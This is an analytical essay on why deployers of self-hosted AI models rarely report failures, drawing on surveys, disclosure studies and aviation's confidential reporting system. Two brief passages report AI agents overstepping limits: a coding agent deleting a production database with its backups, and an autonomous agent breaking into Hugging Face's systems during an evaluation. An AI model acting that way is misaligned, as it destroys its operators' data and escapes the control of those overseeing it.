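# Why organisations that run AI on their own systems do not report its failures, and whether confidential, non-punitive reporting would help

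## Self-hosted AI and the ways its failures can be reported

An organisation can use an AI model through an online service run by the model's developer, or it can install a copy on machines it controls. The second option is called self-hosting, and the deployment is air-gapped if the machines have no connection to outside networks. Self-hosting usually relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) described the advantages for customers, who keep control of their data, can adapt the model to their needs and can run it where they like. The developer sees none of the inputs, outputs or logs, so when a self-hosted model fails, the organisation running it is often the only party able to know. It also has reasons not to tell anyone, including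 embarrassment and legal liability. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed adopting a remedy that aviation has used since the 1970s, in which a body collects reports in confidence and cannot punish the people who file them.

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own servers to sort the messages patients send through its website. In an invented example, a patient writes on a Friday evening that her calf is swollen and she feels a little short of breath, which can be signs of a blood clot. The model files the message as routine, and a nurse opens it on Monday. Bruce (2026) reported in *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* that the hospital group Mass General Brigham had tried six models on 1,303 patient messages. One locally run model matched the cloud services, so a hospital can have a good reason to keep this work in-house.

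The nurse can see the message and the wrong label. The patient knows that she waited, but probably not that software sorted her message. The hospital's technical staff could find the entry in the logs, if the hospital keeps logs and somebody asks. The developer sees none of this, and neither do other hospitals running the same model, where it may be misfiling similar messages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write, states that after an open release developers "lose the ability to observe or trace the model's ultimate use".

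Had the hospital used a service hosted by the developer, the message and its label would both have passed through the developer's machines. The developer might still have missed the mistake, because nothing in the exchange shows that the patient was really ill, and Tse and colleagues grant that hosted providers also have a limited view of what their customers do with a model. Hosting makes a difference after the first complaint, when the developer can look up the exchange, search for others like it (if its contracts allow) and correct the model for every customer at once. A correction to downloaded weights reaches only the deployers who choose to install it. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a survey of internet-exposed servers running Ollama, a program for operating models locally, found that operators very rarely upgraded an installation in place. The finding concerns the serving software, not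 the models, and a server left open to the internet is probably less well maintained than a hospital's. Still, it gives little reason to expect fixes to spread unaided.

### Events, reports and the people who make them

The developer is the organisation that trained the model and could change it. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the hospital. Other firms may stand between them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed in many stages, across several jurisdictions. The hospital may have bought its copy from a software company that had trained it further on medical text, and may never have dealt with the original developer.

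An incident is an event in which an AI system's failure caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have caused harm but did not. The hospital had an incident if the patient's clot travelled to her lungs over the weekend, but only a near miss if a nurse read through the routine pile on Friday night and telephoned her. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents too and call the harmful ones "harm events", so counts from different authors may not be comparable.

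Near misses matter because they are so common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of staff-reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Their review also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow the same proportions. If they do, a reporting system that covers only harmful events misses most of the available evidence about what goes wrong. Near misses also leave less evidence, because no patient is injured, nobody sues, and there is often no record unless somebody chooses to make one.

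People often confuse confidential and anonymous reports. The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it, or can contact the author for a short time, but does not pass on the author's identity. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who wrote it. Anonymity protects the author better but prevents the recipient from asking follow-up questions, which is a serious drawback when a report's usefulness may depend on which version of the model was running and what instructions it had. The author can be an individual, such as a nurse, or an institution, such as her hospital, and withholding the nurse's name does not hide the hospital's.

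Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. One practical reason is that an authority can check whether a hospital reported a death, since a death leaves other traces, but cannot count the near misses a hospital kept to itself. Mandatory reporting also fits badly with anonymity, because a regulator cannot tell who has complied if reports are unsigned. For AI, the mandates are still narrow. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) concluded in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May 2026, most AI deployments worldwide lay outside any incident reporting framework.

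### From the failure to the developer

The developer will learn of the misfiled message only if someone notices the failure, attributes it to the model, decides to report it and finds someone to report it to, and that recipient passes on something the developer can use.

Noticing an AI system's errors depends on keeping something to compare its output with. Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription model, is free to download, and Fortune (2024) reported that one version had been downloaded over 4.2 million times in a month. Researchers and engineers found that it sometimes inserted passages nobody had spoken. Nabla, a company whose medical note-taking tool drew on Whisper, deleted the original audio for privacy reasons, according to Tom's Hardware, so a doctor who doubted a transcript had no recording to check it against. Nabla replied that it had used Whisper only as a baseline for training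 its own model, which made none of the errors when the company tested it on the 187 recordings where Whisper had failed. That is a fair reply to the charge that the tool inherited Whisper's faults, but it is weaker evidence of the tool's own error rate, since the recordings were ones on which a different model had failed, and it does not address the deletion of the audio.

The Whisper case also shows that failures can be found without a report from the deployer. Outsiders tested the model, and OpenAI said it used such findings in its updates. Anyone can do the same with any downloadable model, which is an advantage of open weights. But outsiders use their own recordings and settings, so they cannot find out what one hospital's copy, with that hospital's instructions and add-ons, did to a particular message.

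Tracing an AI failure to its source is difficult. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, in which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had recognised that an AI agent was responsible, but the public learned whose models were involved from OpenAI, which revealed five days later that they were its own and had been running in an internal evaluation. A self-hosting hospital cannot count on the developer to come forward, because the developer has no records of the event. The hospital has to work out for itself whether the fault lay in the model, in the instructions its staff wrote, in software that cut the message short or in somebody's later training. According to Tse and colleagues, further training can accidentally erode a model's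 safeguards even when the data is ordinary and harmless.

A hospital that knows about a failure and is willing to report it may have no contract with the developer and no address to write to. Wei and Heim observe that not every developer offers a channel for reports of harm. People also tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The poll covered consumers rather than hospitals, but a hospital that bought its system from a software company would most likely call that company. Whoever receives the report must then pass on enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the error, without revealing the patient's message or the hospital's name.

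A failure reaches the developer in usable form only if it passes all five steps, so the pass rates multiply. If, for illustration, half of the failures arriving at each step pass it, the share that reaches the developer is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. A non-punitive scheme, in which nobody uses a report to penalise its author, acts mainly on the decision to report. Removing all reluctance would raise the pass rate at that step from a half to one, and the total from 3% to 6%. If the other four steps each let through 90% of failures, the same change would raise the total from about 33% to 66%. Protection from penalties therefore helps most where deployers already keep good records and can tell a model's fault from their own. A scheme may also help at other steps, because the office that runs it gives reporters somewhere to write and staff who do not fear blame may look harder for errors, but it cannot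 recover deleted audio.

### Why the public databases do not fill the gap

Several public databases already collect AI failures. The best known are the AI Incident Database, whose entries volunteers submit and human editors check, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the volunteer database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor 9,218. The monitor's figure is higher partly because of its method. It uses language models to classify clusters of articles from a commercial news service, and because it groups articles within a four-day window, a story that resurfaces a week later can count as a new event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two databases with a third, removed duplicates and entries without actual harm, and counted 9,001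 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

Nearly all of this begins with the press. Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence with the AI Incident Database that most of its contributors read an article about an incident and then submit it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that four named people had supplied half the incidents, and that the leading sources were American and European newspapers. A failure therefore enters the record if a journalist hears of it and thinks it worth a story. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters, much like the five steps above but ending at a database. They rate a chatbot's shocking remark that spreads online as likely to get through, and slow or subtle harm that is hard to attribute and leaves little institutional record as unlikely to. The misfiled message is closer to the second kind,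 and if the nurse had caught it on the Friday, there would have been no story to write.

The gap may be widening. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual failures will get less news coverage as AI becomes routine. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture rather than a measurement.

Companies' official filings do not fill the gaps in press coverage either. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of their incidents with the filings that listed companies must make to the US securities regulator, and found that the company involved had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. Those filings exist to inform investors, so a company may lawfully omit a harm that does not threaten its finances. The sample also includes only incidents that had already become public, so the figure does not measure how many failures stay hidden.

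Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in 2018, using aviation and nuclear power as his models, and expected companies and governments to contribute their own records. Eight years later, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he acknowledged that they had not contributed as he had hoped. He thought companies had held back mainly because they feared lawsuits.

### Where the aviation proposal came from

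Protected channels for reporting AI failures were proposed before the current wave of self-hosting. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, an article in *Science*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) argued that a developer who publishes its own failures damages its reputation, while its rivals may keep quiet about theirs. Each developer therefore does better by staying silent, and all of them learn less. The article suggested that governments might eventually require disclosure, and that until then developers could make an "anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party". The third party would have received the information in identifiable form before anonymising it, so the proposal is closer to confidential reporting than to anonymous reporting, as defined above. The article did not mention aviation, and it addressed developers rather than organisations, such as hospitals, that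 run somebody else's model.

In *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, Shrishak (2023) objected that catalogues built from media reports record harm after it has happened and so do not prevent it. He wanted deployers, developers and designers to report near misses, including how somebody had averted a serious incident. He suggested aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting as a model. NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter describes the American version, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in the same terms and also calls it independent.

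The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for a voluntary American hub for reporting AI incidents, modelled partly on aviation's reporting system. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a legal scholar's argument that the European Union should separate the reporting of AI incidents from liability for them, as aviation does. Wei and Heim are more doubtful about the comparison with aviation, because competition may discourage AI developers from volunteering information and because general-purpose models do harm in many industries, whereas aviation's reports come from one. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a commentary on New York State's new AI law, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should span the whole deployment supply chain because open weights make it harder for developers to observe incidents. For a self-hosted model, that would include the organisation running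 it, such as a hospital, as well as the company that trained it.

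## Why deployers keep failures to themselves

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a deployer that reports no failures is keeping some to itself or hasn't noticed any. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, none of them "previously discovered or disclosed". Those firms may have kept quiet about the incidents or never looked for them.

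Surveys suggest that many organisations are poorly equipped to detect or investigate AI failures. WitnessAI's *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026) asked about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Among organisations already using or trying them, 49% monitored them continuously, and 18% had a list of all their agents that the security team had approved. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and risk managers, found in its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* that only 43% of respondents were at least fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leadership or to regulators. HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. WitnessAI and HiddenLayer sell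 AI security products, so both gain from alarming results, but respondents have little reason to claim not to know when that answer reflects badly on them.

Some AI failures are much easier to notice than others. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, mentions a coding agent that deleted a production database and all its backups in nine seconds, which anyone would notice without monitoring software. A model that occasionally files an urgent message as routine is harder to notice. Mills also cites a study by BSI, the British standards body, in which three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year and fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. On those figures, at least a quarter of the businesses had a failure and no formal process for dealing with it. They presumably learned of it by chance or from a complaint,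 and missed others.

### The organisation's motives

One motive is embarrassment, as a case from Australia illustrates. A review that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department was published in July 2025 with invented quotations from a federal judge and references to reports that did not exist. An outside academic named Rudge spotted the errors, and the Australian Financial Review reported them in late August, according to Fortune (2025). A corrected version, dated 26 September, stated for the first time that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Rudge called this a "confession, albeit buried in the methodology section", according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings but, according to Cyber Daily, had not confirmed whether AI caused the mistakes.

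In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) recalled that it had described its proposed AI tools to the department in advance. After an internal assessment, the department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing software code, running in the department's own account on Microsoft's cloud. Both organisations therefore knew that a language model was involved, but the public did not. Nothing in the letter suggests that anyone at either organisation had seen the false citations before Rudge did, and careless checking would explain the July version just as well as concealment. The case also only partly matches self-hosting. Deloitte and the department were customers of the model's developer, but the model ran on a cloud company's machines.

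Evidence from Canada comes closer to showing an organisation trying to limit its embarrassment. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Deloitte report for a provincial government on the shortage of nurses and doctors, which cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. According to internal emails reported in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026), Deloitte had helped the government write its response to the news outlet investigating the report. The government had paid for the report and published it, so it shared Deloitte's interest in how the failure was reported. Exposure can also cost money. Western Australia wants a refund from Deloitte for an AI-aided university report with fake references and wrong sums, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*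 (Stanciuc, 2026).

These cases involve consultants' reports, probably because any reader of a published report can look up its footnotes. People outside a hospital have no way to check how its model sorted a patient's message.

The role of liability is harder to document. If the hospital reports the misfiled message and the patient later sues, her lawyers may ask for the report, which would establish when the hospital knew about the fault. Several legal protections can prevent this to differing degrees. McGregor blamed fear of lawsuits for companies' failure to contribute to his database, but he was an outsider to those decisions, which organisations discuss privately with their lawyers. Hiding a failure can also create liability. Andy Lunsford, who runs the cybersecurity firm BreachRx, told the news site Cybersecurity Dive that a company hiding a serious breach exposes itself and its executives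 to far greater liability when the breach comes out. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* quotes the US securities regulator's enforcement chief as saying he is looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. He is concerned with the use of AI rather than its failures, and his warning, like Lunsford's, will influence only companies that expect to be found out.

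Competition gives some deployers more reason to stay silent than others. A trading firm that reports a model's error also reveals that it uses the model, what for, and perhaps how it has set the model up. A hospital has fewer such secrets. Economists call the damage from giving this information to rivals a proprietary cost, and *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) lists it among the standard explanations for why companies withhold bad news. Avin and colleagues' argument that companies benefit from silence when their rivals keep quiet was about AI developers, and no public case seems to establish that a deployer hid an AI failure for competitive reasons. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that this does not happen, since a firm protecting a secret is unlikely to explain its silence. Government secrecy differs from all these motives because staff on a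 classified project may be willing to report a failure but legally barred from describing it to outsiders.

Finally, a deployer gains little by reporting. The hospital can rewrite its instructions to the model, or replace the model, without telling anyone, and its report would mainly benefit other hospitals. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a report from the AI-governance research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. If the rules demand so little after a break-in that made headlines around the world, a hospital has little reason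 to expect much from reporting a sorting error. Some schemes do try to reward reporting. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site on which MITRE, an American non-profit, offers companies incentives to report in confidence. Its examples are malicious acts, such as tampering with a model or cloning a voice, rather than ordinary mistakes by a model.

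### What listed companies tell investors

Researchers can partly test how much organisations volunteer by comparing listed companies' public filings with failures that other people have recorded. Chincholikar and Chawla took the 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each of these incidents, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events for the following 12 months.

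Filings identified four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. For three more, a filing reported a resulting lawsuit or investigation without adequately describing the incident itself. For 278 incidents, Chincholikar and Chawla found only general language about the same sort of technology or harm, and for 22 they found nothing related. The general language covered both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company whose chatbot had defamed somebody might have warned investors about chatbots or about lawsuits over content, but not about the two together.

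The count of four looks sound. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 randomly chosen incidents with no disclosure and found that their search had missed nothing. The three lawsuit cases are less certain, because a second person who classified them independently disagreed about all three. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar rate, but the two studies drew partly on the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

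Neither result means that companies broke the law. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that they do not show that any company was required to disclose a failure, and that the United States had no general duty to report AI incidents in the period. They also did not search press releases, company blogs or statements by regulators. Companies that did not tell investors about a failure may still have reported it to others. Banks in several countries, for example, must report operational failures to their supervisors, and those reports rarely become public.

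Most of the incidents that companies disclosed to investors had cost a great deal of money or led to legal disputes. Zillow, an American property company, recorded losses of about $304 million when it closed a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million in connection with the restructuring of Cruise, its robotaxi company. Four of the seven disclosures, counting the three doubtful ones, appeared in sections on legal proceedings or contingent liabilities. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a disclosure. Seven cases are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern is consistent with companies disclosing failures when accounting rules or a court leave them little choice.

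A more basic limitation is that the study includes few cases like the hospital's. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and most of the time the company had built the system it was running. The company was purely a deployer in only 14 cases. Two of those 14 led to a specific disclosure, compared with none of the 58 in which the company was purely a developer. This is weak evidence that deployers are more forthcoming, because reclassifying either of the two would remove the statistical significance. Like the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, this one covers only incidents that were already public.

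Filings elsewhere are similar. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a harm. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found a similar rise in over 30,000 American filings, from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, and many of the passages were generic. Jaworski had no independent list of incidents to compare with the reports, so we don't know how many should have disclosed a harm. Still, the two studies show that companies' general statements about AI risk have increased much faster than their accounts of particular events.

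### The employee's motives

An organisation cannot report failures that its staff do not tell it about, and staff have reasons for keeping quiet that are unrelated to the organisation's liability in a lawsuit. At a hospital, a nurse who opens a message on Monday that the model misfiled as routine may worry that her manager will ask why nobody read the routine messages over the weekend. The technician who wrote the model's instructions may suspect that they caused the error.

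HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a British survey of 2,400 executives and employees by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Of the employees, 28% had seen an AI tool at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. Of the executives, 90% believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns. If the other seven in ten employees do feel safe, that belief is right about most staff, but executives who hold it see no reason to set up a protected channel for the rest. Writer also suggests that employees under pressure to embrace AI keep quiet because they fear looking resistant to innovation.

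Even admitting to using AI can make colleagues think less of someone. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the software company Atlassian, describes an experiment in which office workers judged the same email from the same imaginary colleague. Some read a note explaining that the colleague had used AI, and others read a note that did not mention AI. They then rated the colleague's competence, effort and laziness, and said whether they would recommend the colleague to a senior leader. Atlassian calls the result an "AI penalty". Real teams may be kinder to people they know, but the experiment has the advantage that only the note differed.

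People who expect such a penalty hide their use of AI, so they cannot openly report its failures. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) cites a survey of 2,037 American workers for the software company WalkMe, in which 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. The decline is encouraging, unless people have just become warier of admitting it. In the Writer survey, 16% of employees said they were using AI tools that their employer had banned. To report a failure that endangered someone else, they would have to admit breaking the ban. Self-hosting has the same problem, since an employee may be running an open-weight model without the organisation's knowledge.

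Staff and organisations have different motives for not reporting, so they need different protection. A regulator's promise not to fine the hospital doesn't protect a nurse whose manager resents her report. She needs a rule against retaliation, but even with one, the hospital's lawyers can still decide not to pass her report on.

### Surveys of concealed breaches

The best figures on deliberate silence come from cybersecurity, where companies have been deciding for years whether to disclose attacks. VikingCloud, a security company, surveyed 200 cybersecurity leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland in 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 48% had failed to tell their executives or board about a "material" incident in the past year. The main reasons they gave were fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public or drew in regulators (44%), and worry that their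 leaders would respond punitively (40%). Concern for the organisation and fear of punishment were thus about equally common, and both discouraged reporting even inside the company, before anyone considered telling an outsider. Tech.co's *48% of Cybersecurity Bosses Have Failed to Report a Cyberattack This Year* adds that 71% said they might not report a breach.

Scott Kimpel, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, told Cybersecurity Dive that the survey was too general to support many firm conclusions. He pointed out that many companies' plans require staff to inform the board only in very limited circumstances, and that VikingCloud had not defined a "material" incident. Some of the 48% may therefore have followed their companies' procedures. VikingCloud also had not asked whether the companies were publicly traded, so it is unclear how many had a legal duty to disclose. Kimpel's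 criticism weakens the 48% figure more than it weakens the reasons respondents gave, since people who didn't tell the board because their plan didn't require it would not normally cite fear of punishment.

Sussman (2026), in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*, reports on a survey of 1,200 people by Bitdefender, another security company. Roughly half had experienced a breach or security incident in the past 12 months. Of those, 55.2% said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they believed it should have been disclosed, though a company lawyer might have disagreed. The figure was similar for managers (56.8%) and practitioners (53.5%), so the people passing on the instruction had often received it themselves.

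Bitdefender's surveys don't show whether concealment rose, fell or stayed level between 2025 and 2026, although the company presents the 2026 figure as a plateau after a steep rise from 42% in 2023 to 57.6% in 2025. In its announcement of the 2025 results, Bitdefender gave 57.6% as a share of everyone surveyed, whereas the 2026 figure covers only people with a recent incident. Those who said yes in 2026 make up about 28% of the whole sample, and we don't know what the others would have answered.

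HiddenLayer's survey is the one that deals specifically with AI. In it, 31% of respondents did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past year, and 53% admitted that they had withheld breach reporting for fear of a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. The 53% probably includes older breaches or breaches unrelated to AI. At most 69% could have known of an AI breach in the past year, and more than three quarters of them would have had to hide one to produce that figure. HiddenLayer also gives two sample sizes, 250 respondents in its press release and more than 500 security professionals in its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026). The survey is reasonable evidence that fear of a backlash keeps some companies quiet about breaches, but a poor basis for estimating how many.

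An AI security breach also differs from an AI mistake because it usually involves an attacker, who may reveal it. According to Sussman, attackers now threaten to publish stolen data or inform regulators if the victim does not pay, which makes silence riskier than it used to be. No attacker is likely to expose an error like the hospital's misfiled message. Disclosure laws also cover breaches but not most AI errors. For both reasons, organisations probably keep quiet about AI errors more often than about breaches. However, many errors are also less shameful, and no survey seems to have asked organisations that run their own models about this.

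### When reporting pays

Silence is often the sensible choice for a deployer that considers only its own interests. A simple rule shows when. Suppose the deployer knows about a failure and can report it in confidence. Let q be the chance that outsiders discover the failure anyway, and let d be the chance that the report exposes the deployer, for example through a leak or a careless description. The deployer loses Su if the failure comes out after it has stayed silent, and Sr if the failure comes out after it has reported. Reporting costs c, mostly in staff time and legal advice, and brings a benefit b, such as help in fixing the fault.

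Silence costs the deployer q·Su on average. Reporting costs c, minus the benefit b, plus Sr times the chance of exposure. That chance is q + (1 − q)d, because outsiders may find the failure anyway, and if they do not, the report may still give its author away. The deployer reports if

q·Su + b > c + [q + (1 − q)d]·Sr

The figures in the table are invented. In every row Su is $4 million, c is $20,000 and b is $10,000.

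| Chance of outside discovery (q) | Chance that the report exposes its author (d) | Loss if exposed after reporting (Sr) | Left side: q·Su + b | Right side: c + [q + (1 − q)d]·Sr | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | $3 million | $210,000 | $1,025,000 | Silence |
| 5% | 1% | $3 million | $210,000 | $198,500 | Report |
| 1% | 1% | $3 million | $50,000 | $79,700 | Silence |
| 1% | 1% | $1 million | $50,000 | $39,900 | Report |

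If the chance of discovery is 5% and the scheme exposes three in ten report authors, the deployer strongly prefers to stay silent. Cutting the exposure rate to one in a hundred is enough to change the decision, but only narrowly, since the deployer would be indifferent at a rate of about 1.4%.

When the chance of outside discovery drops to 1%, the deployer no longer reports under the same discreet scheme. Even with perfect confidentiality (d = 0), both sides would equal $50,000, so the deployer would have no reason to prefer reporting. In the last row, some form of legal protection reduces the loss after reporting to $1 million, and the deployer reports.

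Deployers need more protection before they will report a failure that outsiders are less likely to discover. If the chance of exposure through the report is 1%, a deployer can tolerate a loss of up to about $3.2 million after reporting when the chance of discovery is 5%, but only about $1.5 million when it is 1%. Self-hosting therefore increases the protection needed, because it removes the developer from those who might find out. Protection that is sufficient for accidents with many witnesses may also be too weak for failures that only the deployer can see.

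Protection alone cannot persuade a deployer to report a failure that is unlikely enough to be discovered. Below a 0.25% chance of discovery, the left side is smaller than the $20,000 it costs to file the report, so the deployer would stay silent even if exposure after reporting cost it nothing. A scheme can then succeed only by making reports cheaper to file or more rewarding.

The obvious alternative is to punish concealment more harshly. In Cybersecurity Dive's account of the Bitdefender survey, the company's analysts suggest that changing behaviour may require making disclosure "feel less punishing", or else making secrecy impossible to justify. The rule allows for both, but a larger Su, the loss after silence, favours reporting only in proportion to q, the chance of discovery. In the third row of the table, Su would have to rise from $4 million to about $7 million before the deployer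 reported. If q were 0.1%, Su would have to rise to about $43 million. Threats work best where inspectors, attackers or journalists are likely to discover the failure, but deployers there already have more reason to report. Some penalty for concealment is still necessary when reporting costs more than it brings, because if Su and Sr were equal, the deployer would never report, however discreet the scheme.

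The rule treats the organisation as a single person, but the employee surveys give good reason to doubt that. The nurse has her own decision to make, and she risks almost nothing by staying silent because nobody may ever learn that she noticed the mistake, whereas she might lose her job if she reports it. The rule also considers one failure at a time, although a fault that nobody fixes tends to recur. If each of ten similar failures has an independent 1% chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. A hospital will therefore find silence riskier if it considers its whole record rather than a single failure.

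The rule is based on self-interest, so it also leaves out duty. Some people report because the law requires it or because they want to spare the next patient, and the rule will underestimate how many do. Putting real numbers into it would also be difficult because nobody knows q, since failures that outsiders never discover are missing from every count.

Giving organisations that file reports warnings drawn from everyone else's could change the result without any further legal protection. In the third row of the table, the deployer would report if b rose from $10,000 to $40,000, and early notice of a fault in a system that sorts urgent messages could plausibly be worth the extra $30,000. However, the warnings would be worth little until many organisations had joined, so the first members would have to report at a loss or receive some other inducement. And if the scheme published its warnings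 to everyone, which is the best way to protect patients, hospitals that do not report would receive them too.

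## How aviation's confidential reporting system works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain about 25 miles west of Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach when it was 44 miles from the runway. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude he had seen on the chart's side view of the approach. The map view on the same chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet until a point called Round Hill, which the aircraft had not reached. He noticed this minimum but decided it did not apply. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that unclear air traffic procedures had led the crew to descend too early, although the chart should have warned the captain.

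### A warning that stayed inside one airline

Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting*, a NASA presentation for private pilots, identifies their airline as United. Since January 1974, United had let pilots report safety problems anonymously through an internal programme and had promised not to punish them. After landing, the crew reviewed the approach, realised how early they had descended, and reported it.

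According to the NTSB, the airline took the report seriously. Its representative contacted the Dulles tower, run by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He came away believing that controllers would give this clearance about 30 miles out and follow the flights on radar when they had time. The airline also reviewed the approach with several of its pilots, all of whom read the chart correctly. It decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and sent its own crews a notice about descending too early, which TWA's crews did not receive.

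The airline's programme had got a crew to admit an embarrassing error, which is often the hardest part. But the airline had only one case, and several pilots had read the chart correctly, so it had reason to treat the error as one crew's lapse rather than one that any crew might make. A body that collected reports from all airlines might have judged differently, because TWA had written to the FAA in July 1970 that the confusion over such clearances was potentially disastrous. The US Air Force had raised a similar question in 1967. The FAA had therefore known of the problem for years, and the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act among the causes of the crash. The usual explanation, that people died because the industry had no way to share a warning, is therefore incomplete.

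Witnesses also told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked the FAA for a reporting system with immunity, and the FAA set one up. However, the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a history of the accident, gives more weight to another response, requiring airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The later fall in such crashes is therefore poor evidence for the value of reporting.

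### Why the FAA gave the system to NASA

In the spring of 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme and promised to waive disciplinary action against people who reported in time. Almost nobody used it. AOPA's magazine article *Secret is safe*, which draws on an account of the early history from Linda Connell, a later director of NASA's system, states that the FAA received no reports in the first six months. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law journal article (Eisenbraun, 1980), puts the increase after NASA took over at about tenfold, which implies that the FAA had received a few.

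Pilots had reason to distrust the FAA. From 1968 to 1971 it had collected reports of near misses between aircraft under a promise of immunity. According to Eisenbraun, the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and it abandoned the scheme. Many participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. When the FAA tried again in 1975, the Air Line Pilots Association said that the FAA could not be the one to receive the reports.

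NASA had no power to fine anybody or suspend a licence. Its researchers at the Ames centre in California were studying why people make mistakes in aviation, so it also wanted the reports for its own work. NASA and the FAA signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the FAA still pays for the system and offers the legal incentives, NASA runs it, and people in aviation supply the reports.

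The organisations representing pilots, controllers and aircraft owners agreed to recommend ASRS to their members only after the FAA made changes, including removing airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database. An equivalent AI scheme would hide which AI model had failed, leaving the developer with little information to act on. NASA has since been less strict and has issued alerts that name a particular engine.

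Billings, a founder of ASRS, said that it received 1,464 reports in its first quarter. NASA sent out 130 alerts based on them and received replies to 108, and the recipients were acting on 70. The FAA's failed programme had offered a similar waiver, so much of the increase in reports was probably due to their going to NASA instead of the FAA. Some of it may also have been due to the pilots' and controllers' organisations, which began recommending the system at the same time.

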